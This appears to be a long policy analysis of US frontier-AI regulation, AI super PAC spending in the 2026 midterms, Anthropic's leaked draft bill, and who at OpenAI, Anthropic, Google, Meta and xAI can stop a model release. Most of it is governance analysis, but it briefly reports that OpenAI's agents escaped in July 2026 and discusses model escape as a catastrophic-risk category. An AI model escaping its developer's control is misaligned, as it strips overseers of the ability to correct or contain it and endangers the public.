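The experiment covered AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, not human extinction, and it did not test what people would give up for safety. The AP-NORC poll suggests that Americans value safety more than some of the things they might have to give up for it. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. About half thought promoting innovation was highly important, and slightly fewer thought the same of competing with China.

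Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the November 2026 midterms (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). A town that turns away a data center gives up tax revenue and construction work. But residents can object to noise or electricity bills without thinking about extinction, so the votes show only that people will give up some economic benefit to block a nearby project.

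Pollsters could learn more by randomly dividing respondents into groups and naming a different loss to each, such as a higher subscription price, a Chinese lead in AI or a two-year delay to new medical treatments. The medical delay would probably reduce support most, since 57 percent of Annenberg's respondents expected AI to benefit medical research.

### Three state laws

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

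SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

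New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it will also require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, but will give them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law.

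Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

The California and New York legislatures each passed a ban on releasing dangerous AI models, but neither ban became law. Both states did enact publication and reporting requirements. Legislators may have satisfied the public's demand for regulation without giving anyone a new power to stop a model's release.

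#### What the laws ask of directors

The California and New York laws place their main duties on the company, not on individual directors. California's SB 53 involves directors most directly through its whistleblower rules, which require a large developer to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and to share those reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This makes it harder for managers who want to launch a model to keep a warning from the board, though the directors don't have to act on it.

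Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to monitor compliance with laws central to the business. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court let such a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The plaintiffs alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. An AI company's directors would probably need a similar system for monitoring compliance with SB 53. Such claims are hard to prove, however, and the business judgment rule usually protects a board that considers the reports it receives.

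The fines alone are too small to change a large company's decision. Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fictional company Cedar would lose $450 million by delaying a model for three months, which is more than it would pay for a hundred maximum fines. Disclosure is likely to matter more, because customers, journalists and plaintiffs can judge a company against its published framework.

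### Whether legislators follow the polls

The three state laws cannot be a response to the September 2026 polls, because the governors had already signed them all. Legislators could have noticed earlier polls, in which at least half of Americans had said since 2023 that they were more concerned than excited about AI.

There is little direct evidence that polls influenced the laws. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, published polls in which most Californians supported SB 1047, but Newsom then vetoed the bill. After the veto, he asked a group of experts for recommendations, and the findings written into SB 53 cite the experts' work, so expert advice has a documented role in that law. Legislators may have paid attention to polls without recording it, and public support may have encouraged them to try again after the veto.

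Statements by politicians can also look like responses to polls when they are not. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported Public First's results alongside Senator Chris Van Hollen's call for mandatory safeguards and testing. Public First had finished interviewing only the day before the story appeared, so its poll is unlikely to have changed his mind.

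Research on other issues gives a rough idea of how often majorities get their way. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed changes to federal policy between 1981 and 2002. Even when about 80 percent of the public wanted a change, the government adopted it only about 43 percent of the time. They found that wealthy people and organized business groups had much more independent influence than average citizens. Other political scientists have objected that the rich and the middle class agree on most issues, so their influence is hard to separate. On AI, Lundgren and Tallberg found that the two groups agree on the direction of policy but differ in how strongly they prefer safety.

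Candidates' behavior is better evidence of what politicians believe about voters. Annie Andrews, a Democrat running for the Senate in South Carolina, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". The nickname suggests that she expected voters to care about data centers, though not necessarily about extinction.

### Money in the midterm elections

Much of the AI industry's election money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. They were also active in state races, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026).

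Two rival networks dominated the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national standard that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that the money not go toward elections.

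According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the super PACs backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm aim partly to punish lawmakers who push for state AI rules. Their main target was Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

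The defeat could still influence state legislators, who now know that writing an AI law may bring an expensive campaign against them and that the other side may spend even more to defend them.

After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centers and intrusive AI products. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

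The table shows seven of the races in which the networks spent money. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. A dash means neither source lists spending by that network.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Micah Lasher |
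| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), including money from an allied data center group | – | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Sam Forstag (D) |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
| Colorado 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Manny Rutinel (D) |
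| Alabama 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | – | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Public First called the results a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation, but its own candidates also had mixed results. In Florida, where the two networks backed opposing candidates, Leading the Future's candidate won.

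Party affiliation explains most of these outcomes better than AI does. Democrats won six of the seven races in the table, one of them a Democratic primary, and also won control of Congress. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits opposition to data centers with helping to shape key races. But Republicans backed by the safety network lost along with those backed by its rival, so voters do not seem to have chosen candidates based on their position on AI safety.

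A committee's overall win rate is an even weaker measure of its influence. White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that industry committees give small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that served as a model for the AI committees, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. Such donations may earn a legislator's goodwill without changing who wins.

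The midterms are therefore some evidence that ties to AI companies had become a political liability, but they do not show that many people voted because of existential risk.

### The dispute over state laws

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law on the same subject, which is called preemption. AI companies have a practical reason to want this, since fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow. Critics fear that Congress will replace state laws with something weaker. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

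Public opinion partly supports both sides. In Annenberg's survey, 52 percent wanted the federal government, rather than the states, to take the lead on AI regulation. Since 65 percent also thought that government had done too little, many of those who preferred federal leadership presumably wanted strong federal rules, not just an end to state ones.

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk and would set standards for those evaluators. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that it would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. A company has less reason to reorganize around the state laws if it expects Congress to pass such a bill soon.

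### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

To block a model under the draft bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

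Independent evaluators would register with the department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Companies could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

For existential risk, the requirement that a danger be imminent may matter more than the number of casualties. If evaluators think a model has a 1 percent chance of escaping within five years and killing a million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths, 200 times the bill's threshold of 50. A judge could still refuse to block the model because a 1 percent chance over five years does not look imminent, and by the time the danger was imminent, the model might already have escaped.

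Hashim objected mainly that evaluators would need no license and that the government would find it very hard to block a model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that before ordering a model blocked, the court would have to consider how the order might harm the model's developer, its users and the public, but not how failing to block the model might harm anyone. He thought such an order would probably be harder to get under the bill than under existing law.

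Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that congressional offices had asked what the company's ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He said that the casualty threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold. He argued that the power to block models is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that "the bar can't be so high" that the government never uses it. He admitted that the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

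In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply at length and rejects much of it. He argues that the government should be able to stop a frontier model immediately and let the company challenge the decision afterward, because some mistakes are irreversible. He says the government has already done this informally with Anthropic's Fable 5 model, so a formal procedure could also protect companies.

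When Anthropic circulated the draft, it was in a legal fight with the Pentagon and had recently seen officials use their powers against it, so its concern about abuse was reasonable. But a rule that protects Anthropic from a hostile administration would also make it harder for a responsible administration to restrain a reckless competitor, so the other side's concern is reasonable too.

Amodei has since asked for stronger rules. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote on December 1 that Amodei's proposals had been received coolly outside the company. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei conceded on December 7 that the draft would have overridden too much state law, and said that federal rules should mainly set a minimum. He also promised to support mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees,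 and rules that could delay or block a model on safety grounds.

The dispute shows that a company may respond quickly to a small, well-informed audience. Anthropic promised changes within days of the leak, after criticism from a few dozen specialists. Broad public support for regulation had not stopped it from circulating the original draft. Ordinary voters are unlikely to have read the bill, so experts who read such bills may be needed to turn a general demand for regulation into pressure over particular clauses.

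### Whether companies changed before the laws took effect

If companies expect a law, they may comply early to avoid a rushed change later or to persuade legislators that a stricter law is unnecessary. With safety frameworks, the timing suggests that the law followed company practice instead. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before Newsom signed SB 53, which largely required what the leading companies were already doing. The companies may have been responding to the general prospect of regulation, but they also had other reasons, including promises to governments and the beliefs of their staff.

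Under SB 53, a company that ignores its own framework now risks a fine. That gives it a reason to keep its promises, but also to make them vague.

The case that companies are complying early with Illinois's audit requirement is slightly stronger. Six companies agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, more than a year before the state's first required audits, but they may have done so to please the president.

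So far, the prospect of regulation has visibly changed how companies try to influence the law, but there is less evidence that it has changed which models they train or when they release them. Executives and investors spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, and Anthropic wrote a bill. They would have had little reason to do either if they thought legislators would never act.

### Testing the effect of a law

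Researchers could compare companies just above the $500 million revenue threshold in the California and New York laws with companies just below it, before and after each law took effect. If the larger companies began testing for longer or delaying more launches while the smaller ones did not, the law would be the likely cause.

This comparison is difficult because very few companies train frontier models. If there were three on each side of the revenue threshold, the six could be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Even if all three regulated companies improved more than all three unregulated ones, this would happen by chance one time in 20. With five on each side, the same pattern would happen by chance only one time in 252, which would be much more convincing. AI companies also grow too fast to stay near the threshold. A company with $400 million in annual revenue that grew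 by 45 percent, as Anthropic did in one quarter of 2026, would have $580 million and be subject to the law.

Comparing the same company at different dates would avoid some of these problems. For the Illinois audits, researchers could compare how long a company tested its models in three periods: before the governor signed the law in July 2026, between the signing and the first audits in 2028, and after those audits. A change soon after the signing would suggest that the company was anticipating the law, especially if companies the law did not cover made no similar change.

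Board minutes would provide the most direct evidence, and courts sometimes order companies to produce them. The minutes would link public opinion to a company's decision if they showed that directors delayed a launch because they expected public anger to lead to an audit or a new law.

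## Who inside an AI company can overrule its leaders on safety

At OpenAI and Anthropic, bodies above the chief executive have some power to stop a dangerous model. At Google, Meta and xAI, founders control the votes that elect directors, so they might soon replace a board that defied them.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. The nonprofit's board had six members, and no shareholder could elect or remove them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the business but had no board seat.

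On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The other two directors were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day. The board gave almost no further explanation.

Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. The staff also had money at stake. Many had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman.

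No one had the legal power to reverse the board's decision to dismiss Altman. The directors gave way because they would otherwise have controlled a company with hardly any staff. Altman returned after four days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The crisis tested whether a board could remove a popular chief executive, which is harder than delaying a model. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review blamed the crisis on a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the directors could not have stopped that launch, whatever their legal powers, because they did not know about it beforehand.

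Staff and investors turned against the directors, so a board that wants to stop a model needs the staff to accept its reasons. Public fear of AI could make a delay easier to defend, but there is no sign that it influenced events in 2023.

### What two attorneys general required of OpenAI

Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces OpenAI's effort to restructure to Altman's removal and return. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, because the nonprofit was a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all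 of humanity".

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan in October 2024. OpenAI dropped its original plan the following May, and in October 2025 Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, allowed a revised one to proceed. The business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit kept the sole right to appoint the corporation's directors and the power to remove them.

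The attorneys general also secured three commitments on safety:

- On safety and security questions, the business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of stockholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the business's board but can attend its meetings and receive the same information as its directors.

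Under the first commitment, directors of the fictional company Cedar could not count the $450 million cost of a three-month delay as a reason to launch. But OpenAI's directors could still argue that a delay would deprive people of new medicines or help a less careful competitor, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone.

#### What the committee can do

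Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release it. The committee can then intervene.

The committee's power over training is less clear. The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) promises a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over safety-related actions in development and deployment, but it mentions halting only releases. A power to halt only releases would have come too late when OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026.

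There is no public record of the committee stopping a model that management wanted to release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in late 2025 whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. The California agreement requires annual public reports on the company's progress toward its mission and regular meetings with the attorney general's office, but it doesn't require OpenAI to disclose the committee's vetoes.

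Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The restructuring weakened his argument by making the committee's authority part of an agreement with a state, but the committee would still have to use that authority to prove him wrong.

Many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that such directors would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Under the Delaware commitments, at least two nonprofit directors had to be off the business's board within a year, and Kolter is one of them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, is only a nonvoting observer on the business's board.

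#### How OpenAI could weaken the committee

The nonprofit must give the California attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. It must give at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general may hire experts to review any of these three changes at the nonprofit's expense.

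The agreement calls for notice to the attorney general but doesn't state that he must approve a change, though he could go to court to enforce the agreement. The nonprofit keeps control only as long as it holds a special class of stock, which its own board may decide to give up. Repealing the charter clause of Birch, the other fictional company, would require the votes of two-thirds of its shares. OpenAI's nonprofit board could begin to weaken the committee with far fewer people, but it would risk a lawsuit and a public fight.

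One skeptic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the agreement because its structure was hurting the price of a stock market listing. Both parties would have to consent in writing to end the agreement, so California could refuse. Its attorney general is elected and would have to defend a concession to voters.

#### What the campaigns contributed

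Not For Private Gain, a coalition that included former OpenAI employees and legal scholars, published an open letter in April 2025 urging the attorneys general to preserve the nonprofit's control. OpenAI abandoned its original plan about two weeks later, crediting discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

The timing suggests that the campaign helped, but Jennings had begun her review six months before the letter appeared. Her office attributes OpenAI's change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. The campaigners probably gave legal arguments and public support to the officials, who had the power to block the deal. OpenAI was also in a hurry because part of a planned investment by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the restructuring.

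The OpenAI campaign is the clearest case of outsiders obtaining board-level safety oversight at a frontier AI company, but it doesn't show that mass fear of extinction produced the result. Much of the campaign's argument relied on charity law, and it addressed two officials whose permission OpenAI needed. Other AI companies have no charitable assets to protect, so the same campaign would not work against them.

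### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold a special share, Class T, that lets them elect and remove certain directors. In 2023, the trust could choose one of five directors, and that number was set to rise in stages to three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trust now has the right to choose four of seven.

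The trustees also choose their own successors. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) says they serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit, and must notify a board committee before appointing anyone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Most companies on Nasdaq need an independent committee for this work, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

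Anthropic's seven founders jointly control a single Class F share, according to the company's *Form S-1* (2026). The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The prospectus warns buyers of ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of such votes.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that each founder holds about 240 million ordinary shares. Together, the founders' ordinary shares make up roughly a tenth of the company's stock and carry their own votes. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shares, so outside investors gain influence only when the founders are divided. The Class F share disappears once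 the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

#### If the trust and the founders disagree

If the trustees want to hold back a model that the founders want to release, they cannot order a halt. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management and strategy. They have to persuade or replace the directors they chose.

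If all seven directors vote, the trust's four win by four votes to three if they vote together, but lose by the same margin if one of them sides with the founders. A vacancy can also cost the trust its majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's four seats was still empty in early October 2026, five months after a director resigned. The other six directors could have split three to three, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have cast the deciding vote on whether to overrule his own management.

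Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four seats has an extra approval requirement. The trust's majority is therefore least secure when that seat is empty.

Anthropic's structure makes it much easier for its founders to slow down than for anyone else to force them to. If the founders were the cautious side in a dispute, they could decline to release a model, and the trust's directors would have to order a launch or replace the chief executive.

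If the founders tried to weaken the trust through an ordinary charter amendment, the trust's directors could refuse to pass the required board resolution. The charter that loops examined also required the trust's consent to convert its special share into an ordinary one. But Anthropic had not published the trust's separate founding agreement by early October. Before the listing, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust, according to Fortune.

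The listing gave employees a larger role. They hold Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes on only a few matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, employees could help overrule the trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff helped overrule its board in 2023 by threatening to resign. Employees might side with founders they know over trustees they rarely meet, or they might defend the trust, since many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety.

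#### Whether anyone has used these powers

The trust has appointed directors, including Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

There is no public record of Anthropic's trust or board stopping a model against management's wishes. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) describes the founders' own example of restraint, a model whose wide release they delayed because of its cyber capabilities. That decision shows that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes slow down, but not that anyone could force them to.

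The prospectus also leaves some doubt about who makes the final decision. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on a dangerous release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks the filing does show who can pause a release, but urges investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

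Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October 2026, its members were the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be good at resisting pressure and choosing capable directors, but they would probably rely on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous. Christiano, an expert on that subject, was one of the first trustees. He left in 2024 and now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit.

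### Founders' votes at Google, Meta and xAI

A founder can control a public company while owning a small part of it if some shares carry extra votes. Suppose founders hold a fraction *s* of a company's shares with ten votes each, and everyone else's shares have one vote each. The founders' fraction of the votes is

10*s* / (10*s* + 1 − *s*).

This is more than half once *s* exceeds one-eleventh. The founders could therefore sell 90 percent of the company and still elect every director.

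Google's parent, Alphabet, has ten-vote shares of this kind. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a little over half of its votes, although neither has run the company since 2019. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman and controls about 60 percent of its votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in early 2026, has a similar structure that gives Elon Musk significant voting power.

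Directors at these companies still have legal duties, and a board could vote to delay a model. But a controlling founder who disagreed could replace the directors and so undo the vote. The three companies' safety frameworks leave release decisions with management, and none gives an independent body a veto.

Google considered giving more legal independence to DeepMind, the London laboratory it bought in 2014. DeepMind's leaders negotiated for this for years, partly because they did not want a single company to control very powerful AI. The talks ended in 2021 without an agreement. Google already owned the laboratory, so it had no pressing reason to concede.

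xAI gave up a legal commitment it already had. Musk founded it in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation. The company had dropped that status by May 2024, with no public announcement. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its own founding mission. Few people outside xAI knew about the change until journalists reported it more than a year later, so reputational pressure had no chance to prevent it.

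Meta's founder has majority control but has agreed to let outsiders overrule the company on some decisions. After years of criticism over what it allowed on Facebook, Meta created an Oversight Board in 2020 and promised to follow its rulings on individual posts. The board has no authority over AI models, and Meta would give up much more by letting an outside body delay a major release than it does by deleting or restoring one post.

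### What shareholders have asked for

Investors in American companies can put proposals on the ballot at annual meetings. Most proposals are advisory, so the board may ignore even one that wins a majority. Investors have submitted several proposals about AI at large AI companies, but in those with well-known results, they mostly sought disclosures about misinformation rather than the power to stop a model.

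If controlling founders vote against a proposal, the overall result understates its support among other shareholders. Support among those shareholders is *v* / (1 − *c*), where *v* is the share of all votes in favor and *c* is the founders' share of all votes. The table applies this formula to four votes, with rounded figures.

| Company and meeting | Proposal | Votes in favor | Votes of controlling founders | Estimated support among other holders |
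|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | About 18% | A little over 50% | More than one-third |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | About 17% | About 60% | A little over 40% |
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | About 21% | None | About 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Board committee on AI | About 10% | None | About 10% |

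The estimates for Alphabet and Meta are probably low because they assume that every shareholder voted. If Meta's other shareholders cast only three-quarters of their votes, Zuckerberg accounted for about two-thirds of the votes cast, and support among the others was about 51 percent. Jeff Bezos holds a large block of Amazon shares, but it is far from a majority, so leaving him out would raise Amazon's figure by only about a percentage point.

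Founder control made it impossible for the proposals at Alphabet and Meta to pass, but it does not explain why the proposals at Microsoft and Amazon failed by wide margins, since no founder could decide the vote there. Large investment funds hold much of the stock in these companies and often side with management. They may also have thought a new report or committee unnecessary.

The Amazon proposal came closest to asking for board-level oversight and received the least support. The companies and the details of the proposals differed, so we can't conclude from one vote that investors dislike oversight more than disclosure. But the vote is no evidence that shareholders would have forced a board to give someone a veto.

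These votes also took place before the alarm of 2026, and investors might now vote differently. But they may have fewer proposals to vote on. In November 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped reviewing most companies' decisions to leave proposals off the ballot, so companies can now exclude them more easily.

### The companies and the three tests

OpenAI comes closest to passing all three tests of a board-level safety commitment.

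| Company | Adopted above the chief executive | Names who may stop a model | Costly to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, by the nonprofit's board in agreement with two attorneys general | Yes, the Safety and Security Committee, at least for releases | Partly, because changes require notice to the state and could lead to a lawsuit |
| Anthropic | Yes, through the charter and the trust | Not clearly, since the trust chooses directors but cannot stop a model itself | Yes, though the founders and employees can together overrule the trust |
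| Google | No | Management only | No |
| Meta | No | Management only | No |
| xAI (SpaceX) | No | Management only | No |

OpenAI's overseers have a clearer veto than Anthropic's, but Anthropic's are more independent because none of its trustees has a financial stake in the company. Neither group has publicly overruled its company's managers on a model, which is consistent with the oversight being symbolic but does not prove it.

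### Whether insulation from shareholders protects safety

The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that Anthropic has long argued that its safety mission requires control by people who do not answer to investors. OpenAI's experience in 2023 supports part of this argument, because its investors pressed for the return of a chief executive whom its directors no longer trusted. An investor who owns shares in one AI company loses money if a rival gets ahead during a delay, but founders who cannot be voted out can accept that loss.

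Vonk objects that Anthropic has deliberately removed shareholder oversight, which leaves seven founders and five trustees in charge of a system that millions of people use. He sees government as the only remaining outside check. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that Anthropic's mission "needs machinery" (Gadinis, 2026, in *Berkeley Law professor*).

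The two sides are partly talking about different people, overseers and executives. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's safety committee insulate overseers from investors, who then can't as easily keep them from stopping a profitable model. Extra votes for founders insulate executives. This protects safety if the founders are more cautious than investors, but removes a check on them if they are less cautious. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's founders have similar protection from shareholders, so how they use it depends on their own judgment.

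The public may not have lost much influence through these arrangements, because shareholders had rarely used their votes to demand safety. Microsoft's investors could have demanded more oversight in 2023, but four-fifths of the votes went against a proposal that asked only for a report. Investors also don't seem to mind giving up control. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's figures showing that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

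Founders who control shareholder votes still need outside funding. Zinner reports that Anthropic had committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Its record listing raised enough to cover the first year, but the company will probably have to raise more. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of its stock, have no ordinary vote, but suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing. If public anger made lenders or suppliers nervous, they could demand better terms or stricter safeguards without winning a shareholder vote, though they could just as easily demand faster growth.

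## What the companies did as public alarm rose in the second half of 2026

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, delayed models and joined four other companies in a safety accord with the president. Over the same months, Americans heard a run of alarming news about AI, and in September most told pollsters that they worried about human survival. If public alarm affects AI companies' decisions, it should have done so in this period. But employees, officials and prospective investors were also pressuring the companies, so a decision that followed public alarm may have had a different cause.

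### The July letter

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, they asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were especially worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

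A copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The number later passed 1,300. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) names several senior signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies within hours.

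The signatories wanted to be able to slow down later, with a government checking that everyone else was slowing down too. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They faced the same problem as the fictional Cedar, which would lose money by delaying alone but gain if all five companies delayed.

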